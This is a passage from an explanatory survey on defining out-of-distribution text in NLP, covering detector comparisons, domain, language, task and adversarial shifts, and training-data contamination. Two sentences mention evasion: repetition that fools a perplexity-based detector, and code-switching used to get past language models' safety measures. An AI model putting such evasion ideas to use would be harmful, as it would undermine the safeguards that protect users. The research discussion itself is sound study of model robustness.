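Arora and colleagues offered the most developed formal definition for text in 2021. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, φ_s, which help to predict the label, and background features, φ_b, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. They assume that

p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b)

p(φ_b|y) = p(φ_b)

p(φ_s|y) ≠ p(φ_s)

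The top line means that the two groups of features are independent. The other two mean that background features are equally common under every label, while semantic features are not. A background shift is a change in p(φ_b). A semantic shift is a change in p(φ_s), and typically happens when texts belong to a category missing from training. (Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" differently, for any change in p(y|x).) If both change, Arora and colleagues classify the shift by the more prominent change. They leave out changes of task, because users usually know what a system is for.

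Moving from film reviews to the sentence about the beer would be mainly a background shift, since "beer" and "service" replace "plot" and "acting". But the sentence does not fit the assumptions. "Cold" is praise for beer and criticism for soup, so whether it counts for or against depends on the background. "Delicious" is common in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews, so the two groups of features are not independent either. The definition also classes anything that predicts the label as semantic, even if it has nothing to do with meaning, so the marker "FROM-ORG-A" in the imagined customer emails would be a semantic feature. Arora and colleagues acknowledge making the assumptions for simplicity.

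### Testing two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets

They used this framework to compare two ways of detecting OOD text. The first relies on a classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its preferred label:

s_conf(x) = max_y p(y|x)

The other relies on a language model's average word probability:

s_ppl(x) = exp( (1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t|x_1, …, x_t−1) )

This is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. With either detector, a low score counts as a sign that the text is OOD.

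The assumptions lead to a prediction. By Bayes' rule, and with ∝ meaning "is proportional to",

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_b|y) p(φ_s|y) p(y) ∝ p(φ_s|y) p(y)

The background term drops out because it is the same for every label. An ideal classifier's confidence should therefore not respond to background shifts, while perplexity should respond to both background and semantic shifts. Arora and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 200 features. As expected, confidence did better when the semantic features changed, and it did not improve as the background shift grew.

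For real text, they fine-tuned small versions of RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2 as the perplexity detector, each with a little over 100 million parameters. They also trained a word-count classifier on labelled examples from both datasets to see how easily the texts could be told apart. The table gives AUROC in per cent for all 14 pairs. The last column is RoBERTa's accuracy on the new data minus its accuracy on its own test set, in percentage points.

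| Training data | New data | Perplexity | Confidence | Word-count classifier | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 categories | News, 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 | Not applicable |
| DBPedia, 4 categories | DBPedia, 10 other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 | Not applicable |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 | +0.6 |
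| IMDb | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 100.0 | −6.3 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 99.8 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 86.6 | 61.8 | 100.0 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 99.8 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 97.0 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 99.7 | −4.4 |
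| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 | −8.3 |

The top two pairs are semantic shifts, in which the new texts belong to categories the classifier has never seen. The other 12 are background shifts, with six between sentiment datasets followed by six between NLI datasets. Of the sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews of different lengths, and Yelp contains business reviews. Confidence was the better detector for both semantic shifts, and perplexity was better for 11 of the 12 background shifts.

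The prediction held up fairly well, but the results also show that how easily a shift can be detected has little to do with whether a model fails. The word-count classifier separated SST-2 from Yelp and SNLI from RTE equally well, at 99.8%, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Yelp and fell by 22.6 on RTE. The warning from perplexity was slightly stronger for Yelp, where accuracy did not fall. The direction of transfer also matters, as it did with film reviews and tweets. A model trained on SNLI lost accuracy on RTE, but one trained on RTE did better on SNLI than on its own test set.

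Confidence tracked the drop in performance better in these two cases, because the classifier was less confident on RTE than on Yelp. But that makes it a measure of expected errors and a poor measure of whether text comes from a different distribution. The division between the detectors also does not always hold. A larger version of RoBERTa detected the shift from IMDb to Yelp much better, and Arora and colleagues suspect that it had also learned some background features.

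### Where both detectors failed

Arora and colleagues also tried eight challenge sets, seven for NLI and one of IMDb reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment. Perplexity detected HANS, the template-based set described earlier, with an AUROC of 98.3%. It did much worse than guessing on three other sets:

- 19.6% when the test's creators added "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair.
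- 27.5% on pairs that test reasoning about numbers.
- 4.5% on pairs in which one sentence repeats the other but replaces a word with its opposite.

All three contain a lot of repetition, so GPT-2 assigned them higher probabilities than ordinary MNLI pairs. An attacker could use repetition to get past such a detector.

Confidence scored between 51.6% and 63.7% on seven of the eight sets, not much better than guessing. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation, such as the one with shared words, remains confident when a challenge set removes it. The edited film reviews were the hardest to detect. Perplexity scored 53.5%, confidence 63.7%, and even the word-count classifier only 77.5%. Changing a few words can reverse a review's meaning while barely changing its distribution of words.

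### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better engineering will not fix these failures. A confidence detector measures the classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A film review that mixes praise and criticism should produce low confidence even though it is in-distribution, while a job application containing "outstanding" might get a confident "positive". Detectors that measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data have a related weakness, because a classifier need not represent differences that don't help with its task.

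Most of their experiments use images, but they include a test on NLI. They used a BART language model already fine-tuned on MNLI and set each of four detectors to accept 95% of MNLI pairs. The detectors also accepted 82.6% to 88.4% of pairs from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia, and 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, whose sentences all come from image captions. They therefore did no better than chance at telling SNLI from MNLI. It is less clear whether this would harm anyone, because there is no need to reject captions that the model handles correctly.

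Li, Lu and colleagues also consider the obvious remedies. More training data reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, so detectors that rely on this uncertainty get worse as the data grow. Adding an "anything else" category works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. When they trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", it learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

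They would like future detectors to estimate p(OOD|x), the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is the right target, but it has the same problem as the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, p(OOD|x) depends on p(x|OOD), so someone has to specify what OOD text looks like before anyone can estimate p(OOD|x).

### A drop in performance

Another approach is to define OOD by its consequences. Alongside their definition of OOD samples, Yang and colleagues consider a model OOD if its performance on the new distribution is "significantly worse" than on the original one. Guérin and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which a set of inputs S is OOD for a model f if

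accuracy of f on S < τ

where the user chooses the threshold τ. This at least gives a definite answer, but only for sets of inputs, and the answer depends on the model and the threshold. In one of their examples, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the pictures in steps. Nothing in the figures shows where OOD begins.

A single sentence has no accuracy rate, so whether the sentence about the beer is OOD would have to depend on the set it belongs to. The SST-2 model did slightly better on Yelp than on film reviews, so Yelp reviews are not OOD for that model under the definition Yang and colleagues use. The result changes if the baseline is a model trained on Yelp, which scored 98.2% there, 3.8 points above the SST-2 model's 94.4%. The same comparison shrinks the failure on RTE. A model trained on RTE scored only 75.1% on it, compared with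 67.5% for the model trained on SNLI, so the shortfall is 7.6 points instead of 22.6.

The more serious objection is that a definition based on performance is circular. Suppose a model does badly on a set of tweets, and its developers explain that the tweets were OOD. If "OOD" means "a set on which the model does badly", they have explained nothing. The claim that models do worse on OOD data also becomes true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. Such a definition is still useful for monitoring, for example to raise an alarm when accuracy falls below 90%, but explaining the fall requires a description of the data that does not mention the model's score.

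### Outside the scope of the model or the task

Guérin and colleagues think that people who want to prevent errors should look for errors directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Any other input is "out of model scope". If the film-review classifier labels the sentence about the beer positive, the sentence is in scope. If "cold" misleads it, the sentence is out of scope, though it might be in scope for another model.

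For safety, this is a better target than OOD. The model's error rate was higher on SST-2 (6.2%) than on Yelp (5.6%), so a perfect OOD monitor that accepted every SST-2 sentence and rejected every Yelp review would accept the dataset with more frequent errors. It would let through every error on SST-2 and discard all the Yelp reviews the model got right.

As a definition of OOD, however, model scope is circular in the same way as a drop in performance, and it no longer refers to a distribution. If a model misclassifies an ordinary film review, that review is out of scope, even if it came from the same source as the training data. Guérin and colleagues accept this, since they propose to replace the concept of OOD for monitoring rather than to define it. Their definition also assumes that each input has one correct answer, but people may disagree about the correct answer for a comment such as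 "It was fine".

Defining OOD by the task instead of the model avoids the circularity. An input is then OOD if its correct answer is not among the labels the system can give. The job application in the earlier email-sorting example is OOD by this definition, but the sentence about the beer is not, because its correct label, "positive", is available. This definition is fairly clear for classifiers, but it excludes most of the failures that NLP researchers call OOD, including those on tweets, RTE and HANS. It also hardly applies to a language model that can reply to any request in its own words.

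Researchers who study images also disagree about whether OOD detection should identify inputs from new categories or inputs that a model is likely to get wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined". They explain that earlier work looked for inputs from new categories, while some recent work aims to detect model failures and therefore includes shifts that leave the correct label unchanged.

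### OOD relative to a declared population

The most workable definition treats OOD as a relation between two populations rather than a property of a single text. Researchers would declare a reference population P, such as English film reviews posted on IMDb up to 2011, and a comparison population Q, such as English restaurant reviews posted on Yelp. They would also state how they sampled each population and which difference between them is of interest. Data from Q are then OOD relative to P. For a single text, the likelihood ratio between Q and P can be combined with an assumption about how often texts from Q arrive to give the probability that the text came from Q.

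This definition doesn't depend on a model's performance, so an experiment can refute the claim that accuracy falls when a model moves from P to Q. The move from SST-2 to Yelp refutes it for one model, and the move from SNLI to RTE supports it for another. The definition also fits Yu and colleagues' point that a claim of robustness has to specify the shift. Because it doesn't require the vocabulary to change, it can cover the edited film reviews, which are hard to tell from the originals.

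Defining out-of-distribution (OOD) text relative to a declared population has drawbacks. Two teams can declare different populations and disagree about whether the same sentence is OOD without either being wrong. A developer could choose a population so broad that nothing counts as OOD, or so narrow that every failure does. The boundaries of a population such as "film reviews" are often unclear, and for models pretrained on undisclosed web text, outsiders may be unable to describe the population. Even when the two populations being compared are clear, many short texts are about equally likely in each, so whether they are OOD remains uncertain.

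The definition is also least useful for inputs that nobody anticipated. A developer who has named restaurant reviews and tweets as comparison populations can test for both, but a user might paste in a legal contract, which belongs to neither. A list of comparison populations will always be incomplete for a system that has to recognise any unfamiliar input and decline to answer.

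## Are domain, language, task and adversarial shifts one kind of failure?

A film-review classifier may do badly on tweets, a model trained mostly on English may do badly in Swahili, and almost any model makes more mistakes when someone rewords its inputs to mislead it. Researchers call all of these, and failures on new tasks, out-of-distribution failures. In each case the model does worse on the new inputs than on its usual test set, but the four kinds of failure have little else in common. To interpret a failure, we need to know what changed, whether everything else stayed the same, and which population of inputs the result describes.

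| Shift | What changes | What should stay the same | Can researchers name a target population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Topic, genre, style or medium | The task, the labels and the rules for assigning them | Usually, if they describe where the texts came from |
| Language | Vocabulary, grammar, spelling and often script | The content and difficulty of the questions, and the scoring | Usually, although the boundaries of a language are partly social |
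| Task | What the model has to do, and often the set of possible answers | The model, and the standard for judging success | Rarely, because nobody knows how probable each task is |
| Adversarial | How someone selects the inputs | The correct answer to each input | Not one made up of ordinary users |

### Domains and the variety space

Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, give formal definitions of a domain and a task:

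domain = {X, P(X)}

task = {Y, P(Y|X)}

X is the space of possible texts, in whatever form the model receives them, and Y is the set of possible labels. In a pure domain shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes but the task does not. A fair test therefore needs the same labels and the same rules for assigning them in both domains. Researchers can't assume this, because a labelling scheme written for newspaper articles may have no rule for hashtags.

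The definition leaves open where one domain ends and another begins. Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin (2016), in *Towards a continuous modeling of natural language domains*, found conflicting uses of the word. In semantics, a domain is an area of culture with its own terminology, such as a sport. In sociolinguistics, it is a group of related social situations, such as everything people do at home. All the definitions they compare assume clear boundaries, which real collections of text seldom have. NLP researchers have long treated the *Wall Street Journal* section of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, as a single domain of news, though it also contains lists of stock prices, reviews and some prose.

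Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, proposed replacing separate domains with a "variety space". Each text is a point in a space with many dimensions, including topic, genre, dialect and the writer's age. Nobody knows how many dimensions there are or what all of them are. A dataset D is a sample that depends on these hidden factors, V:

D ~ P(X,Y|V)

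The symbol ~ means "is sampled from". A domain is then a region of the space without sharp boundaries, and some texts are more typical of it than others.

Plank supported this view with an experiment on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* was 97.85% accurate on other text from the same source and 92.20% accurate on emails. It scored 92.26% on one collection of tweets but only 67.16% on another. About half the words in the second collection were new to the tagger, compared with 28% in the first. Plank concluded that Twitter is not a single domain. A researcher's conclusion about how well the tagger handles tweets could therefore depend on which collection they tested.

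Unfamiliar words do not explain all the differences. Across all of Plank's test sets, which included other languages, accuracy fell as the share of unknown words rose (correlation −0.70). But without the second collection of tweets and the other languages, there was no significant correlation. The tagger was also slightly less accurate on reviews by people under 35 (86.53%) than on those by people over 45 (87.70%), although the share of unknown words was similar.

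### Can people recognise a domain?

In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell what domain a text belongs to. They hired 12 people to label 9,124 sentences and 1,796 five-sentence passages, with three people labelling each item. The texts came from 11 kinds of source, which Barrett and colleagues call genres, including fiction, interviews, textbooks and video blogs. The annotators also chose topics from the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books under 10 broad topics, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 narrower still.

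To measure agreement, they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, the probability that two people who labelled the same item gave it the same label. P_e is the agreement expected by chance, the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole study match. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. If the 11 genres were equally common, P_e would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Two annotators would then choose the same genre about 57% of the time at a kappa of 0.53, and about 69% of the time at a kappa of 0.66.

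| Label | Kappa for sentences | Kappa for passages |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (11 options) | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Topic (10 options) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Topic (100 options) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Topic (1,000 options, smaller sample) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Annotators agreed less on the narrower topics for passages than for sentences, even though a longer text gives more clues. This is because they could also answer "no topic", and they often agreed on that answer for short sentences. A passage usually had some topic for them to disagree about.

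The annotators' majority choice of genre matched the recorded source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. Some errors were unavoidable, as when all three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. Annotators also confused academic writing, biographies and textbooks, even when they read a whole passage. Barrett and colleagues concluded that genres and topics are hard to divide into separate categories and may fit a continuous space better.

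People could probably agree more than these figures suggest, because Barrett and colleagues wanted intuitions and did not train the annotators towards a common standard. Even without that training, agreement was far above chance, so genre is not an arbitrary label. The results mainly count against defining a target population by a word such as "conversational" and leaving readers to decide what belongs to it. A text's source is on record even when a reader can't guess it. Plank's two collections of tweets show that researchers also need to say how they sampled the source.

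### Where does one language end?

Ramponi and Plank describe transfer between languages as an extreme case of adapting to a new domain, because the alphabet, vocabulary and word order can all change. Plank's tagger scored only 38.00% on Danish and 47.33% on Portuguese. These scores can be compared with the English ones because all the datasets used the same broad word classes.

The boundaries between languages are partly social. *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum et al., 2026) describes languages and dialects as cultural constructs. The division depends on structural differences, but also on a variety's legal status, its place in schools, how standardised its spelling is and how its speakers regard it. Luxembourgish developed from a dialect that is also spoken in Germany, and linguists long considered it a variety of German. Luxembourg recognised it in law in 1984, and a constitutional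 reform made it the national language in 2023. Testing a German model on Luxembourgish text could therefore count as a change of dialect or a change of language, depending on who classifies it and when.

Variation within a language can also cause large failures. Few Luxembourgish speakers learn the official spelling at school, so spelling in informal writing varies a great deal. Lutgen and colleagues took labelled texts in standard spelling and replaced words with variants that people had typed, in proportion to how often each variant occurred. In the texts for intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants, the substitutions changed 78% of the words but only 14% of the characters, and the labels stayed the same.

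A Luxembourgish language model fine-tuned on texts in standard spelling had an F1 score of 57.97 on standard spelling and 46.48 on spelling variants. Fine-tuning on both versions raised the scores to 68.56 and 65.81, though the training set was also twice as large, which may explain part of the improvement. The first model's drop of over 11 points came from spelling alone, so testing a model only on standard text doesn't show that it works on Luxembourgish in general.

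Many people also switch between languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports an average drop of about 11% on questions in 16 combinations of languages. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares results on the same test in English, in another language and in a mixture of the two. All three commercial models did best in English, worse in the mixture and worst in the other language. Mixing lowered scores by between 1.88 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 7.64 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A mixed sentence therefore behaves like a point between two languages, much as the variety space would suggest.

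Code-switching often lowers newer models' scores less, but the result depends on how researchers made the mixed text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), code-switching in synthetic text lowered the score of the older model Gemma 3 27B by 12.9 points and that of GPT-6 Luna by only 1.1. On a set that people had checked, GPT-6 Luna scored 8.9 points lower than on the synthetic set, while Gemma 3 27B's score changed by less than a point. A small drop on synthetic text may therefore not mean that a model copes equally well with sentences that bilingual people would accept.

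### Errors in translated test sets

Translating one test into several languages seems a good way to isolate the effect of language. MGSM, a widely used example, contains 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators translated into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on it and at first found large gaps between languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but 80.0% in French, which is surprising for a language with so much text online.

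Most of the gap between GPT-5's English and French scores came from flaws in the test. The scoring program did not recognise the French way of writing numbers, in which "2.000" can mean two thousand. With a better program, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%. Correcting faulty questions raised the French score to 98.4% and the English score to 99.6%. Together, these fixes reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the new program could read Bengali numerals.

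Some translations changed the right answer. One English question asks how many girls are not in a scout group, but the German version asks how many are. In another, "every second glass" is cheaper in the English version, but every additional glass is cheaper in the German. A model that solves the German problem correctly gets no credit, because the answer key was written for the English one. The resulting errors come from a difference in p(y|x) that the answer key doesn't reflect, rather than from a failure to transfer between languages.

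The repair method could remove questions that were correctly translated but hard to understand in a particular language. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated the process or reworded the original until models could solve them. However, this weakness can't explain the gains from better scoring, and the errors they quote are real. Some gaps between languages also remained. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller model, scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

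MGSM has also become too easy to reveal much about the best models. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic problems in several languages, models scored nearly 100% in every language on the simplest problems, and gaps between languages appeared only at intermediate difficulty. The prompts were translated back into English to check that translation errors had not caused these gaps. On one task, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese than in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests whether models can translate a text into another language and back. On a scale of translation quality, leading open models scored above 88 for languages with plenty of data and below 50 for those with little. This result is compatible with the small gaps on the corrected MGSM, because writing well in a language is harder than solving a sum in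 it.

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same questions about the same material in English and 16 other languages. Average quality in the other languages was 0.077 lower than in English on the study's scale. The loss tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources (a correlation of −0.594). With Portuguese as the baseline instead of English, the average gap was only 0.016. Much of the loss therefore seems to reflect a general difference between English and other languages, including Portuguese, which has plenty of training data.

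### Questions about local knowledge

Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the original's subject matter. A school in Sweden may care more about whether a model knows Swedish history than whether it can answer questions about the United States in Swedish. If the questions are adapted to local needs, the test becomes more relevant but no longer isolates the effect of language.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, designed a test that separates the two. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions about locally relevant topics, based on popular Wikipedia pages. Translators then put the non-English questions into English and the English ones into the other 30 languages. This allows two controlled comparisons:

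- The same local questions in their own language and in English, so that only the language changes.
- Local questions and translated English questions in the same language, so that only the content changes.

In the first comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on average when asked about a place in the local language rather than in English. For example, it would tend to do better on a question about a Bengali radio station in Bengali. One version of Mixtral scored 5.4 points lower in the local language. Switching from English to another language can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the model and on where the relevant facts appeared in its training data.

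In the second comparison, a model's scores on the two sets of questions differed by up to 22 points for some languages. The differences went in both directions, so the average difference across languages was close to zero for most models. The source of the questions had little effect on which models scored higher. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore suggest that translated tests may be adequate for comparing models but less suitable for deciding which languages need more work. Machine translation also lowered models' scores by 2% to 34% compared with human translation.

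Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average of the 11 models, at 34.4%, but its scores differed by almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. The gap can't be attributed to language alone, because the native speakers wrote different questions for each language, and some sets may have been harder.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examines when a translated test can stand in for a local one. It compares 29 models' scores on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with their scores on six tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. After allowing for each model's size and proficiency in the language, translated scores explained another 12.8% of the variation in scores on Skolprov, whose content overlaps with MMLU's, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (3.8% to 25.3%). Translated scores explained no significant further variation in scores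 on a test of facts about Sweden. That test was also the only one with open-ended questions, so either the local content or the format could be responsible.

For language shifts, researchers can often name a population, such as Swedish school pupils or people who write informal Luxembourgish. Attributing a low score to the language is harder, because the questions, the translation and the scoring often change with it.

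### Two views of task shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* leaves out changes of task, while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* includes them. The two papers concern different kinds of system. Someone who uses a sentiment classifier is unlikely to give it a pair of sentences for natural language inference. A general language model has no single intended task, and its users may ask it to summarise a contract and then write a poem.

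What counts as a new task is also unclear. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* accepts small parts of a larger problem as tasks, such as learning where English grammar allows the words "any" and "ever". On that view, a language model performs thousands of tasks whenever it writes a paragraph. If a task means something like "translation", a model may rarely face a new one.

Under Ramponi and Plank's definition, a change of task alters Y, P(Y|X) or both, so the scores before and after may not be comparable. For example, 60% accuracy is poor for deciding whether reviews are positive but very good for choosing among 1,000 topics. It is fairer to keep the new task fixed and measure how much a model improves after training on it.

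The remaining difficulty is naming a population of tasks. Researchers can average a model's scores over 50 tasks, but they seldom have reason to think those tasks are a random sample of any population. A company could sample its users' requests to estimate how often its model handles them well, but that estimate would cover only the tasks its current users bring, not new tasks in general.

### A task shift with a known distribution

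Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied artificial tasks for which these problems disappear. In-context learning is the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. In this experiment, each task was a rule for turning a list of ten numbers, x, into a single number, y:

y = w · x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_10x_10

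The weights w define the task. The model saw pairs of x and y that followed the same rule, and had to predict y for a new x. Without noise, ten pairs are generally enough to determine all ten weights.

Every w had the same length, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two points measured how different the tasks were. Goddard and colleagues chose one point as a pole and trained 12 models, each only on tasks within an angle φ of the pole. φ ran from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and at 180° the training tasks covered the whole sphere. They then tested the models on narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

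Models trained on a cap of less than about 120° did well on new tasks inside it and worse outside. Above that threshold, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. Adding noise to y moved the threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of layers in the model or the number of dimensions left it at about 120°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of a sphere's surface, because most of the surface lies near the equator. Models trained at the 120° threshold therefore generalised to the remaining 6% or so of tasks, not to a third of them. A 90° cap contains half the surface, and models trained on that did not generalise fully. In three dimensions, a 120° cap contains only 75% of the surface, but the threshold was still about 120°, so the share of tasks covered can't be the whole explanation.

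Specialisation helped when the prompt contained only a few examples. Models trained on a narrow cap had learned which rules to expect, so they beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method for this problem, on tasks from within their cap. But a predictor perfectly fitted to the training distribution would always choose a rule inside the cap, so it would fail on tasks well outside it.

Formally, this change of task is a covariate shift. Given enough examples in the prompt, a complete prompt has the same right answer in training and testing, and only the mix of prompts changes. The examples settle the answer, just as adding "Mascara review" settles the meaning of "it doesn't run". Goddard and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which similar models failed when the distribution of x changed, or when the new tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. Success at one kind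 of task shift therefore doesn't guarantee success at another, even for sums this simple.

Nothing similar exists for ordinary language tasks. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how to measure the similarity between tasks in more general settings. No one can say how many degrees separate translation from summarisation, or what share of all language tasks a training collection covers. A researcher can report that a model failed on a particular new task, but there is no comparable population of tasks to which a general claim about "out-of-task generalisation" could refer.

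### Inputs chosen to cause failure

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* lists adversarial inputs alongside rare and out-of-domain ones as examples that people call out-of-distribution. An adversarial input differs from the others in that someone chose it because a model was likely to get it wrong. Its wording may be quite ordinary.

This selection makes the error rate hard to interpret. Suppose models A and B each classify 90% of reviews correctly and make their mistakes independently. If a researcher tests both models on the reviews that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. These scores don't measure how often either model fails for ordinary users. Challenge sets written in advance, such as HANS, avoid favouring one model in this way, but they are not samples of users' sentences either.

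A fair test also requires knowing the correct answer to the altered text. Attack methods usually assume that a small change of wording doesn't change the answer, but the German mathematics problems show how easily this assumption fails. Dropping "not" from the question about the scouts reversed its meaning. Another translator wrote "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", which strictly made the problem invalid, yet most models still solved the intended problem. The number of altered words is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer has changed, so people need to check the altered texts before counting a different answer as an error.

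### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Tests on samples of text and tests with adversarial inputs support different claims. Let P be a population of texts, f(x) the model's answer to a text x, and y the correct answer. Let N(x) be the set of permitted rewordings of x, including x itself, all of which have the same correct answer. Then

average-case accuracy = probability that f(x) = y

worst-case accuracy = probability that f(x′) = y for every x′ in N(x)

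where x is a random text from P. For worst-case accuracy, a single bad rewording is enough to count the text as a failure.

Worst-case accuracy can be far below average accuracy. Suppose each review has 20 permitted versions, and the model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors were independent, the model would get all 20 right for only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of reviews. An attacker who tried every version would succeed on the other 64%, while a user who picked a version at random would get the right answer 95% of the time. In practice, errors on similar texts tend to occur together, so worst-case accuracy would probably be higher than 36%, but it could still be well below 95%.

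Measured worst-case accuracy also depends on which rewordings the researcher permits and how thoroughly the attacker searches them, so two models' results are comparable only if the attackers had the same rules and similar resources. A test can prove that a model is vulnerable by finding one rewording that causes an error, but it can prove that the model is safe only by trying every permitted rewording.

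Some researchers use a less extreme worst case, based on groups of texts or people. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes reporting a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose 90% of a firm's customers write in standard spelling and the model reads 95% of their messages correctly, but only 70% of messages from the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 92.5%, and its worst-group accuracy is 70%. If the groups became equally large, the average would fall to 82.5%. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, the average can't fall below 70%, whatever the mix.

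Ramponi and Plank describe a training method based on this idea, distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for many possible mixtures of the groups in its training data. The method does not require knowing the future mixture, but it assumes that no entirely new group will appear. Worst-group accuracy, unlike the result of an attack on individual texts, describes populations that researchers can name and sample.

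In some applications, adversarial inputs do have a population, because real attackers are among the users. A spam filter, for example, receives messages from people trying to get past it, and a firm can sample last month's spam to estimate how much the filter missed. But spammers continually change their tactics, as Ruder and colleagues point out, and improving the filter gives them a reason to do so. The estimate may be accurate for last month and wrong for next month because the population responds to the model.

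The same text can belong to more than one class of shift. Lutgen and colleagues cite research in which people used code-switching to get past the safety measures of language models, but bilingual people also mix languages in everyday writing with no such intention. For someone protecting a model against misuse, one successful attempt may matter more than average performance. To find out how well a model serves bilingual people, researchers would need a representative sample of what they write.

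## What is out of distribution for a model pretrained on web text?

When Harkare and colleagues tested their film-review classifier on tweets, they knew which reviews they had fine-tuned it on. Someone who asks a commercial language model to classify the same tweets has no such training set to compare them with. The model was probably trained on many tweets and film reviews, and perhaps on the dataset the tweets come from, but outsiders usually can't check because few developers publish their training data.

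### Several training distributions

Modern models are trained further after pretraining. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to practice problems and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the text at this stage depends partly on the model itself. After training, a user's prompt may add worked examples.

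Each of these stages has its own distribution, so a text can be common in one and absent from another. Logic puzzles in a particular format may be very rare on the web but make up a large share of the practice problems in reinforcement learning. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found an extreme case in Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of such puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

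Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, can also differ between models that researchers compare on the same test. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects earlier findings on ten models and XNLI, a multilingual NLI test. Seven of the models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, showed signs of contamination, while the other three, including the older Llama 2 and the first Gemma, did not. Calling XNLI "out-of-distribution" for all ten would therefore be wrong for most of them.

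### Searching an open corpus

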